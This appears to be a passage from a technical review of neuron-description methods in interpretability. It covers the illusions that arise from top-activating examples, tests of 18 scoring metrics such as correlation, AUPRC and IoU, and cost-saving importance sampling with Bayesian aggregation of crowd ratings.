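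Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT represents sentences. Sentences on similar topics get similar activations across the layer, so those that lie furthest in any given direction are often close together and share a topic. A second cause is that each source of text covers only a narrow part of the language. A third is that some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

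Datasets can also differ in how strongly their top examples activate a neuron. When the researchers compared the top ten sentences from two datasets, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so a top ten drawn from both datasets combined would have included nothing from the weaker one. Some of the disagreement between datasets is therefore another case of top examples leaving out lower activations.

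Bolukbasi and colleagues leave images to future work, and the problem may be smaller in image classifiers. But the two heron neurons that Oikarinen and Weng probed with CIFAR-100 show a similar problem. Raters who saw only the top-activating images, of dolphins and dinosaurs, would probably have rejected the correct description, "little blue heron".

One response is to use more varied data and study neurons with a narrower function. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies language-model neurons that each help predict one particular token (a word or piece of a word), and argues that they should behave more consistently than neurons in BERT. It draws its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets, and the top examples for every neuron studied came from at least two of those datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron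 reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that someone can deliberately replace a network's top-activating images, even with a fixed dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy. The top images are therefore not a stable record of what a network does. Oikarinen and Weng hope that descriptions of the whole activation range will be harder to manipulate, but they did not test this.

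### Predicting activations without a description

Several experiments measure what people learn from the images without a description. They don't test whether any particular description is right, but they are useful here because a rater who checks a description against the same images has no better evidence about the neuron.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied 767 neurons in nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. They then had to pick which of two new images, one from each end of the range, activated the neuron more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger networks nor larger training datasets made the neurons easier to understand.

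If people either know the answer or guess, 80% correct means that they knew it in 60% of trials. That is respectable, but people can choose correctly with only a rough idea of what the neuron responds to. For example, someone who thinks the pet neuron responds to animals will correctly choose a dog over an empty street. The test cannot reveal that this idea is too broad, for the same reason that recall cannot.

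The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same 18 example images but chose less extreme new ones, starting at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the neuron more than 99% of the others do. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the 95th and 85th. The neurons that were easiest in the original task did not reliably stay easy, so a clear set of top-activating images is a poor guide to which neurons people understand.

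One objection is that the harder images might belong to a different role of the neuron, which the examples never showed. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, but it was smooth, with a single peak, so they expected the neuron to behave similarly across the whole range. Neuron 136 is a reason for some caution about this inference, because its responses to snow and to dogs could blend into one smooth distribution. If the harder images do belong to a different role, the top images missed it, which strengthens the case against relying on them.

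An earlier experiment tested whether people can tell which part of an image matters to a neuron, which is often unclear from photographs. For example, the top-activating images of a neuron that responds to feathers will mostly show birds, and therefore also beaks, claws and leaves. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made two copies of a strongly activating image, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine top-activating images and chose the copy they thought activated the neuron more.

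Participants who saw example images were right 67% of the time. A control group that saw none reached 60%, apparently by guessing which part of a picture looked important. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible gave 63%. The examples helped, but only by four to seven percentage points. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored 73% with the examples and 62% without, so careless work is not the main explanation. Some trials were hard because the two patches had similar effects on the activation, and accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger.

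Low accuracy here means that ten photographs of birds give raters little basis for choosing between "bird" and "feathers". It does not mean that people would misjudge every description, and "bird" may be good enough for a user who only wants to know roughly what a neuron does.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, found a shortcut in the task with two new images. The strongly and weakly activating images often show different kinds of things. In one trial, it was easier to see that the neuron had nothing to do with monkeys than to work out what it responded to. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with weakly activating images from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes. Accuracy for ResNet-50 neurons was 76.2%, compared with 78.8% before, a small difference with overlapping margins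 of error. The researchers' inspection of the trials suggested that the control had only partly removed the shortcut, so the real effect could be larger.

### When the top images may be enough

There are strong practical reasons to use top-activating images. In *Beyond Top Activations*, a task of rating 15 images cost 5 cents. At that price, labelling a whole probing dataset of 50,000 images for one description would cost about $167 per rater, while rating only the top images costs 5 cents. Random images would be a poor substitute, because a random set of ten from the ImageNet validation set has only about a 1% chance of containing a sea lion. Low ratings are also useful evidence. If "sea lion" does not fit the images that activate a neuron most, it is at best an incomplete description, even if it fits images with lower activations.

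A more ambitious defence is that the problem lies with neurons, and that researchers should describe better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active on any one input. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one thing. If so, the images that activate a feature weakly would show the same thing as those that activate it most strongly, and a few top images would be enough to name it. Oikarinen and Weng think that many neurons have no simple explanation, and that sparse autoencoders are a promising source of units that do.

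Colin and colleagues provide some support, although they used a related technique called non-negative matrix factorization. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and broke down the layer's activations on those images into ten recurring patterns. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest, and gave participants the same prediction task for the pattern as for the neuron:

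| Network | Neurons | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, with the control for the shortcut | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, with the control for the shortcut | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The patterns were easier to recognise each time, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. They also mattered to the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did. The comparison may slightly favour the patterns, because the researchers picked the most prominent of ten patterns but did not select the neurons this way. More importantly, the task used images from the extremes of the range, so it shows that a pattern's top images look alike, but not whether its weaker ones do.

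Evidence on weaker activations comes from a language model. Colin and colleagues report that in a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, one author rated 162 neurons and features using examples from across their activation range, and found the features much more interpretable than the neurons. This evidence is more relevant to the defence, but it comes from a single rater.

Units with a single role would solve only part of the problem, however. Raters would be less likely to accept a narrow description such as "snow" because the dogs are out of sight, but they could still accept one that is too broad. The imaginary pet neuron already responds to only one kind of thing, and "animal" still has perfect recall. To reject "animal", a rater would have to see the bear and learn that the neuron does not respond to it.

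## Testing the metrics on neurons with known classes

A metric scores a neuron's description by comparing the neuron's activation on each image in the probing dataset with that image's concept label. Some popular metrics give a description as broad as "animal" nearly the same score as the correct one. Neurons with known classes can help researchers choose a metric. The class-name check uses these neurons to test the methods that write descriptions, while Oikarinen and colleagues used them to test 18 metrics by checking whether a correct description gets a higher score than a wrong one.

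### The formulas

Several metrics, including recall and precision, turn every activation and concept label into a yes or no. Let *n* be the number of images, *A* the number that activate the neuron highly, *C* the number that fit the description, and *B* the number that do both. Then:

recall = *B* / *A*

precision = *B* / *C*

F1 = 2*B* / (*A* + *C*)

intersection over union = *B* / (*A* + *C* − *B*)

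accuracy = (*n* − *A* − *C* + 2*B*) / *n*

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap measure that Network Dissection applies to image regions. F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Papers define "precision" and "recall" differently, so readers comparing them need to check the definitions. The definitions here treat the activations as the truth and the description as a prediction of them. Other papers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names.

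Other metrics use the raw numbers. If *a*ᵢ is the activation for image *i*, *c*ᵢ its concept label, and *ā* and *c̄* are the averages of the two lists, the correlation is

Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*)²)

Cosine similarity, often used to compare texts, uses the correlation formula without subtracting the averages. Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank before computing the correlation.

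AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, can use graded labels, such as a model's estimate of the probability that an image shows a sea lion. The calculation starts with a strict threshold, so that only the images with the highest labels count as fitting, and lowers it step by step. Each step *k* gives a precision *P*ₖ and a recall *R*ₖ, and

AUPRC = Σ(*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) × *P*ₖ

AUC is the probability that a random active image has a higher label than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. INVERT and CoSy use the reverse, which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC. It compares the activations of images with and without the concept. CoSy also reports the mean activation difference, which is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it.

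### Removing and doubling the labels

The two tests start with the correct description of a neuron and alter its concept labels. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with 50% probability, as if the description covered only half of what the neuron responds to. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many positive labels as before, as if the description were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests.

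A perfect sea lion neuron shows what happens. It is active on exactly the 50 sea lion images among 50,000 and has an activation of 0 on the rest. With the correct labels, every metric below equals 1. The formulas then give these scores for the damaged labels:

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
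| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Doubling the labels makes *C* equal to 100, while *A* and *B* stay at 50. Recall is still 50/50. Accuracy is 0.999, because the activations and labels disagree on only 50 of the 50,000 images. IoU falls to 50/100. When both lists contain only zeros and ones, the correlation simplifies to

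(*nB* − *AC*) / √(*A*(*n* − *A*) × *C*(*n* − *C*))

which here is (2,500,000 − 5,000) / 3,530,000, or about 0.71.

Removing half the labels has the opposite effect on several metrics. Precision stays at 1, since the 25 images still labeled all activate the neuron. The mean activation difference barely falls, because counting the other 25 sea lion images with the 49,950 inactive images raises that group's average activation by only 0.0005.

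### Results for 18 metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real neurons in eight settings. These included the output neurons of an ImageNet transformer and a Places365 network, hidden neurons from two ResNets, units that detect bird features such as wing colour, and output neurons of two language models that each predict one common token. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. These are the average percentages:

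| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails |
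| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Spearman | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |

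A metric passes if its percentage is above 90% on both tests, for the real neurons and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. Inverse AUPRC is borderline because it fails on simulated concepts that appear in about half of all images. WPMI, the earlier version of CLIP-Dissect's formula, passes or fails depending on its settings, particularly how heavily it penalizes common words.

Precision's 45.7% arises because some labelled images are inactive on real neurons. Deleting labels at random, which should leave precision unchanged, therefore raises it slightly about as often as it lowers it.

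The averages don't show that F1 and IoU clearly failed the missing-labels test on the output neurons of the Places365 network, where their scores fell for only 56.8% of neurons. AUPRC fell for 84.4%. The likely cause for F1 and IoU is the cutoff above which an activation counts as high, which the researchers tuned separately for each metric. Suppose that only the top 5 images count as active and that a class has 100 images. A correct description gets an F1 of 10/105, or 0.095. After half the labels are removed, it gets about 5/55, or 0.091. This fall is so small that chance differences in which labels are removed can turn it into a rise. With such a strict cutoff, F1 behaves almost like precision. Correlation needs no cutoff, and its score fell for 99.1% of the same neurons.

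Real descriptions are rarely wrong about a random half of the labels, but the main pattern also held when the researchers removed a quarter or two thirds of the labels, added a third more, or tripled them. They also replaced the random changes with real categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from broad to narrow. They swapped the labels of a class for those of the next broader category, or the labels of a broad category for those of its largest subcategory. The five passing metrics still gave lower scores to more than 90% of neurons each time. AUC gave lower scores to 52% of neurons with a real broader category, compared with 17% with random extra labels, but was still far from passing.

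Most of the mistakes from earlier sections fit one of these two kinds of damage. The description "snow" is missing labels if the neuron also responds to dogs, and so is "underwater" for a neuron that probably responds to blue. "Bird" has extra labels if the neuron responds only to flying birds.

### Why rare concepts cause most failures

Most metrics work well on common concepts. In the simulation, Oikarinen and colleagues varied the share of images that contain the concept and recorded how far each score fell when the labels doubled:

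| Metric | Half of all images | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correlation | 0.478 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Accuracy | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.498 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.493 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

The correlations in the table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a fall of 0.147 is a fall of 0.29 on the usual scale of −1 to 1, from 1 to 0.71.

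When half of the labels are wrong, accuracy falls by exactly the share of images with the concept. An ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation set, so accuracy falls by only 0.001. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of inactive images without the label, has the same weakness because the 50 wrong labels on a sea lion neuron are a tiny part of the 49,950 inactive images. F1 and IoU leave out the images that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, so adding more of these images does not reduce the effect of the errors.

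The results for the bird-feature units support this explanation. Each feature appears in at least 5% of the bird photographs, and far more metrics passed on these units than on ImageNet. Even plain accuracy fell for at least 87% of the units on both tests.

Top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the examples from the highest activations and the rest at random, fails for a related reason. Researchers often use it with language models to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 of each. For the sea lion neuron, the 50 wrong labels are scattered over 49,950 images, so 25 random images have about a 2.5% chance of including one. The correlation therefore usually does not change.

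OpenAI used this kind of sampling to score GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether those neurons activated on all and only the texts that the descriptions covered. They found high error rates even for the descriptions with the highest confidence. Oikarinen and colleagues think the sampling explains the difference between these error rates and OpenAI's scores.

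They also appeal to the common view that AUPRC suits rare classes and AUC does not, which McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove wrong as a general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Correcting a swapped pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. Which metric is better therefore depends on the purpose, however rare the class is.

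AUPRC suits neuron descriptions better than AUC because errors near the top of the ranking matter most. The images there fit the description best, and if many of them leave the neuron inactive, the description is too broad. McDermott and colleagues' result doesn't change this preference, but it does mean that rarity alone doesn't justify rejecting AUC. A researcher who cared equally about every inactive image could reasonably prefer AUC.

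Rare concepts also make some metrics hard to estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the error from using a finite probing dataset. For precision, the error stays below

√(ln(2/δ) / (2*C*))

with probability 1 − δ. If a description fits 50 images, the 95% limit is 0.19. The limit for accuracy has *n* in place of *C*, which gives 0.006 for 50,000 images. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

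Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appears in 0.1% of images and found much larger errors for precision and inverse AUC than for recall and IoU. (They treat the concept labels as the truth, so they call precision "recall" and recall "precision".) Accuracy had the smallest error of the five metrics, but that doesn't justify using it, because accuracy hardly depends on the description when the concept is rare.

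### Ranking correct pairs above wrong ones

The label tests show whether a score falls, but not whether it falls enough to be useful, so Oikarinen and colleagues added a ranking test. They took a set of neurons with known roles, paired every neuron with every candidate concept, and scored all the pairs with each metric. Pairing the 1,000 ImageNet output neurons with the 1,000 class names gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. A good metric should score the correct pairs higher than the wrong ones.

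The researchers summarized each ranking with AUPRC, which here has a second use, as a grade for the metrics. A metric gets 1 if every correct pair outscores every wrong pair, and random scores get close to 0. They chose settings such as the activation cutoff on 5% of the neurons and tested on the rest. The table shows the average over ten settings, along with three versions of the test on the ImageNet transformer:

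| Metric | Average of ten settings | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories | Broader categories, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.703 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.751 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.699 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.643 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.693 |
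| Inverse AUC | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.544 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.127 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.576 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.491 |
| Spearman | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The test is too easy to separate most of the metrics when it uses only the 1,000 classes. Each ImageNet image has only one class label, so no candidate is a broader version of the right answer, and recall scores 0.999. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, with a unit for each, recall's score on the test fell to 0.083. This is because a category that includes all sea lions gets the same perfect recall on the sea lion neuron as "sea lion" does.

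The class-name check has the same gap, because the list of class names CLIP-Dissect chose from included no broader names that it could have picked by mistake.

Spearman correlation does badly because it gives every difference in rank the same weight. Suppose all 50 sea lion images rank above the other 49,950. The Spearman correlation with the label "sea lion" is still only about 0.05, because nearly all of the variation in rank is among images without sea lions, which all have the same label.

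Continuous metrics generally did better than those that need a cutoff. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that turning activations into yes-or-no values discards useful information, and that no single cutoff suits every neuron.

Correlation has the best average, but AUPRC may be the better choice when the labels come from a model. Three of the ten settings used labels from SigLIP, a Google model that, like CLIP, scores how well a text fits an image. AUPRC came first in all three and correlation second. This matters for hidden neurons because few datasets have human labels for everything a description might mention. However, AUPRC led by only 0.013 and 0.034 in two of the three settings, and all three used output neurons.

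Researchers can also build new metrics by combining two that fail in opposite ways, as F1 combines precision and recall. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed both tests on the simulated neurons and scored 0.898 in the ranking test with broader categories, slightly above AUPRC. Other combinations were less dependable; the harmonic mean of recall and inverse AUC, for example, scored 0.889 with the dataset's labels but only 0.008 with SigLIP's. Oikarinen and colleagues consider combining metrics promising but say it needs more study.

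### The problem with cosine similarity

Cosine similarity passed both label tests and came second in the ranking, but Oikarinen and colleagues left it out of the recommendations on their conference poster because of an experiment on the bird-feature units. When they added 1 to every activation and repeated the ranking test, the score for cosine similarity fell from 0.899 to 0.044, while the scores for all the other metrics stayed the same.

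The perfect sea lion neuron shows why. After the addition, its activation is 2 on the sea lions and 1 on everything else. Its cosine similarity to "sea lion" falls from 1 to

(50 × 2) / (√(50 × 2² + 49,950 × 1²) × √50) = 0.06

Adding a constant makes the neuron appear to respond to every image, so a description that fits every image, such as "photograph", now scores 0.9995.

Adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change which images activate it most, and adjusting the next layer's constants can cancel the addition. Hidden neurons often have an average activation well above zero, so the flaw would matter in practice. Correlation avoids it by subtracting the averages first.

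### The limits of passing

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient. A description should not rest solely on a metric that fails them, and even one that passes can give misleading results if the images or labels are poor.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a language model feature that activates on the word "Tom" only after "Hello", in a dataset where "Tom" appears nowhere else. The description "Tom" would fit this dataset perfectly, so precision and correlation would be as high as recall. Only new text with "Tom" in another context could expose the error. The paper also reports an informal check in which descriptions were turned into search patterns and their precision and recall were measured. About half of the features had nearly perfect descriptions, and the rest had ones that were too broad to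 varying degrees.

The way researchers cut text excerpts can also produce a high correlation. Chen (2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*) examined stored excerpts used to score descriptions of language-model features. Each excerpt is 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that doesn't use the description and always predicts activity on the middle token reaches an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations.

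Chen then cut excerpts at random positions, which removed the clue. A model that predicted activations from the correct descriptions reached a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled. Although the correlation formula was the same, a score of 0.73 on the original excerpts would have been weaker evidence for a description than 0.33 on the new ones. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score possible without the description.

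It is also uncertain how well results from neurons with known classes carry over to hidden neurons. Training pushes output neurons towards their class labels, and the researchers measured the ImageNet neurons after softmax, the final step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. As a result, many activations are close to 0 or 1, like the labels. Hidden neurons have more gradual activations and often play several roles.

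The bird-feature units suggest how the metrics would perform on neurons that match a concept less accurately. In a network trained to predict the features, the units were right 96.8% of the time, and correlation scored 0.888 in the ranking test. Simpler detectors, which read the features from CLIP's internal activations, were right 89.8% of the time. Correlation was still the best metric for them, but it scored only 0.468. It may therefore remain the best metric for hidden neurons, even if its scores are no longer near-perfect.

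The label tests included hidden neurons, and the passing metrics did well on those too. But nobody knows the correct descriptions of those neurons, so the researchers instead used whichever class or category had the highest IoU with the neuron's top 0.5% of activations. Those results show that the scores respond to damaged labels, but they cannot show that a metric would pick out the true description.

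On hidden neurons, the choice of metric can change which description method looks best. Zaigrajew and colleagues scored four methods on 100 neurons from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. They measured inverse AUC with generated images and correlation with SigLIP's labels on real images:

| Method | Inverse AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.024 |
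| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.057 |

Describe-and-Dissect ties for last on inverse AUC but comes first on correlation. The two metrics were computed on different images, so the formulas may not explain the whole reversal. All four correlations are also very low compared with those of a clean class neuron. A paper that reported only one column would be misleading. Some recent work reports both kinds of evidence, such as *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which lists AUC on generated images beside correlation on real ones.

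The metrics that pass also require more labels than recall, because they depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Beyond Top Activations*, people therefore label a carefully chosen sample, which researchers can use to estimate the correlation.

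## Rating images from the whole range of activations

*Beyond Top Activations* also uses human raters, but they label images rather than judge the neuron. Workers on Mechanical Turk see a description, such as "sea lion", with 15 images from the probing dataset, and select the images that match it. A program then computes the correlation between their selections and the neuron's activations.

Raters no longer have to guess how broad a description is allowed to be. If the imaginary pet neuron were described as "animal", raters would mark the bear, the monkey and the flamingo along with the pets, and the neuron's low activation on those three would lower the correlation.

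### The cost of labelling every image

Recording a neuron's activations takes one run of the dataset through the network, so nearly all of the expense is in the labels. With fees, a task of 15 ratings costs $0.06, or $0.004 per rating. With three raters per image, a single description costs

50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600

At that price, a study of 1,000 descriptions would cost $600,000.

A random sample takes less work, but even 180 random images have only about a one in six chance of including a sea lion. If none of them shows one, every label is 0 and the correlation is undefined.

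### How mistakes swamp a rare concept

The workers' marks disagreed with ImageNet's labels about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, that is a disaster. Suppose one worker rates every image for "sea lion" and makes mistakes evenly across the dataset:

correct marks = 50 × 0.77 = 38.5

false marks = 49,950 × 0.23 = about 11,500

Even if the neuron detected sea lions perfectly, its correlation with these marks would be only 0.04. A majority vote of three workers reduces the error rate to 13% and raises the correlation to 0.07, but there are still about 6,700 false marks and 43 correct ones. With nine workers, about 1,750 false marks would remain.

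Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread this evenly, since few people would mark a truck as a sea lion. Some of the 23% also comes from ImageNet's labels, because a worker may correctly mark an object that the official label ignores. The researchers limited this problem by choosing classes that seemed fairly unambiguous, but they acknowledge that some ambiguity remained.

The researchers also tried letting the error rate vary between images and descriptions. The distribution that best fitted the ratings still averages 23%, but it puts about a third of the image-description pairs below 10% and about one in eight above 50%. On those last pairs, most workers are wrong, so adding workers makes a majority vote less accurate. Varying the rate gave slightly less accurate correlations than using a single rate of 23%. They suspect that even nine ratings are too few to estimate how hard an individual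 image is, and they kept the single rate.

### Choosing which images to show

Most of the 50,000 images hardly affect the correlation. To see this, let *z*ᵢ be the activation on image *i* after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and let *u*ᵢ be the concept label after the same treatment. Then:

correlation = (1/*n*) Σ *z*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

Each image contributes one product to the sum. For the perfect sea lion neuron, *z* and *u* are both 31.6 on a sea lion and −0.03 on anything else, so the products are about 999 and 0.001. The 50 sea lions contribute 49,950 to the sum, and the other 49,950 images together contribute 50.

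Importance sampling is a standard statistical technique for such lopsided sums. It draws the images with large contributions more often and then gives each of them less weight. The estimate varies least if the probability of drawing an image is proportional to the size of *z*ᵢ*u*ᵢ. The difficulty is that *u*ᵢ depends on the labels that the study is meant to collect. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses SigLIP's guess about whether the image shows the concept. If *s*ᵢ is the drawing probability based on that guess, the final probability is

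*q*ᵢ = 0.8 × *s*ᵢ + 0.2 × (1/*n*)

The second term gives every image some chance of selection, because otherwise an image that SigLIP wrongly scored low might never reach a rater. The exact 0.8/0.2 split matters little, but including some uniform sampling reduced the error by roughly 10%.

After drawing *m* images, the researchers weight each product by the image's probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability:

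estimated correlation = (1/*m*) Σ *z*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / (*nq*ᵢ)

They use the same weights to estimate the average and standard deviation of the labels. They don't need to estimate these for the activations, because the activations are known for the whole dataset.

If SigLIP guesses every sea lion correctly, about 80% of the draws land on sea lions. The weight is 0.00125 for each of these and 4.98 for each of the others, so the average works out as

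0.80 × 999 × 0.00125 + 0.20 × 0.001 × 4.98 = 1

which is the true correlation. Without the weights, the sample would make it look as if four fifths of ImageNet were sea lions.

Better sampling reduces the number of ratings needed, but it does not correct the raters' mistakes, and the weights multiply them. In a sample of 180 images, about 36 show something other than a sea lion, and a single worker with a uniform 23% error rate would mark about eight of them by mistake. Each of these eight stands for nearly 1,400 images in the full dataset, so the weighted estimate again includes about 11,500 false marks.

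The researchers tested the sampling on 2,048 neurons, with 180 images each. They grouped the neurons by how well SigLIP recognised the concept, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns give the average gap between the estimated and the true correlation, as a share of the true one:

| SigLIP's AUC | Neurons | Random images | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27.1% | 26.8% |
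| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 40.8% | 35.1% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 44.7% | 29.9% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51.3% | 21.0% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 67.7% | 8.9% |

For about half of the neurons, importance sampling cut the error by a factor of more than seven. Where SigLIP's predictions were close to chance, it barely reduced the error but didn't increase it. A version that doesn't use SigLIP and instead favours images with unusually high or low activations also clearly beat random sampling, though by less. It could be useful for medical scans or other images that SigLIP handles poorly.

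### Combining the ratings

To deal with mistakes, the researchers replace the majority vote with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, which is the probability that the image shows the concept before anyone rates it, and update it with each rating. Let π be the prior, η the error rate, *m* the number of raters and *r* the number who marked the image. Then the probability that the concept is present is

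π(1 − η)ʳη^(*m* − *r*) / [π(1 − η)ʳη^(*m* − *r*) + (1 − π)ηʳ(1 − η)^(*m* − *r*)]

With an error rate of 23%, each mark multiplies the odds by 3.35 (0.77/0.23), and each rater who leaves the image unmarked divides them by 3.35. The resulting probability, rather than a yes or no, becomes the image's concept label.

The study uses two kinds of prior. One is a fixed 0.05 for every image, which reflects that most concepts are rare. The other is SigLIP's own probability for the image, which the researchers keep between 0.001 and 0.999, according to a summary of *Beyond Top Activations*. For three raters, the formula gives these labels:

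| Raters who marked the image | Majority vote | Fixed prior of 0.05 | SigLIP says 0.001 | SigLIP says 0.5 | SigLIP says 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Under the fixed prior, two marks out of three are weak evidence, because a rare concept produces many more accidental pairs of marks than real ones. SigLIP's prior has a much stronger effect. When SigLIP is as confident as the limits allow, it would take six workers who all disagree with it to change the outcome, so three are not enough.

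In the sea lion example, if three workers with evenly spread mistakes rated all 50,000 images, the fixed prior would give the perfect neuron a correlation of about 0.12. Using SigLIP as the prior would raise it to 0.99 if SigLIP classified every image correctly, but the human ratings would then contribute almost nothing. The ratings matter most for images that SigLIP doesn't classify confidently, and a score that uses this prior depends partly on SigLIP's predictions.

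### Validation against ImageNet labels

The researchers tested the procedure on concepts with known labels. They matched each of ten ResNet-50 neurons with an ImageNet class or category and had nine workers rate 600 images per neuron. These 54,000 ratings would cost about $216 at the usual price. The researchers could then estimate the correlation from a few ratings at a time and compare it with the value from ImageNet's own labels.

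They also ran a simulation with random errors in 23% of the labels. These are the numbers of ratings per description that each approach needed to bring the average error down to 27.5%, as given in the summary of *Beyond Top Activations*, with the cost at $0.004 per rating:

| Images | Combining ratings | Ratings needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Majority vote | 22,560 | $90.24 |
| Random | Bayes' rule | 14,607 | $58.43 |
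| Importance sampling | Majority vote | 1,760 | $7.04 |
| Importance sampling | Bayes' rule | 550 | $2.20 |

Importance sampling accounts for most of the saving. Using Bayes' rule lowers the cost modestly with random images and threefold when combined with importance sampling. The main study used 180 images with three raters each, for a total of 540 ratings, which cost $2.16 per description. That is about 40 times less than random sampling with a majority vote.

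This saving is relative to the $90 sample, not the $600 needed to label everything. The factor also depends on the details of the comparison. In the 2025 workshop version, Oikarinen and colleagues put it at about 60, with the cost of a study falling from $45,000 to $800.

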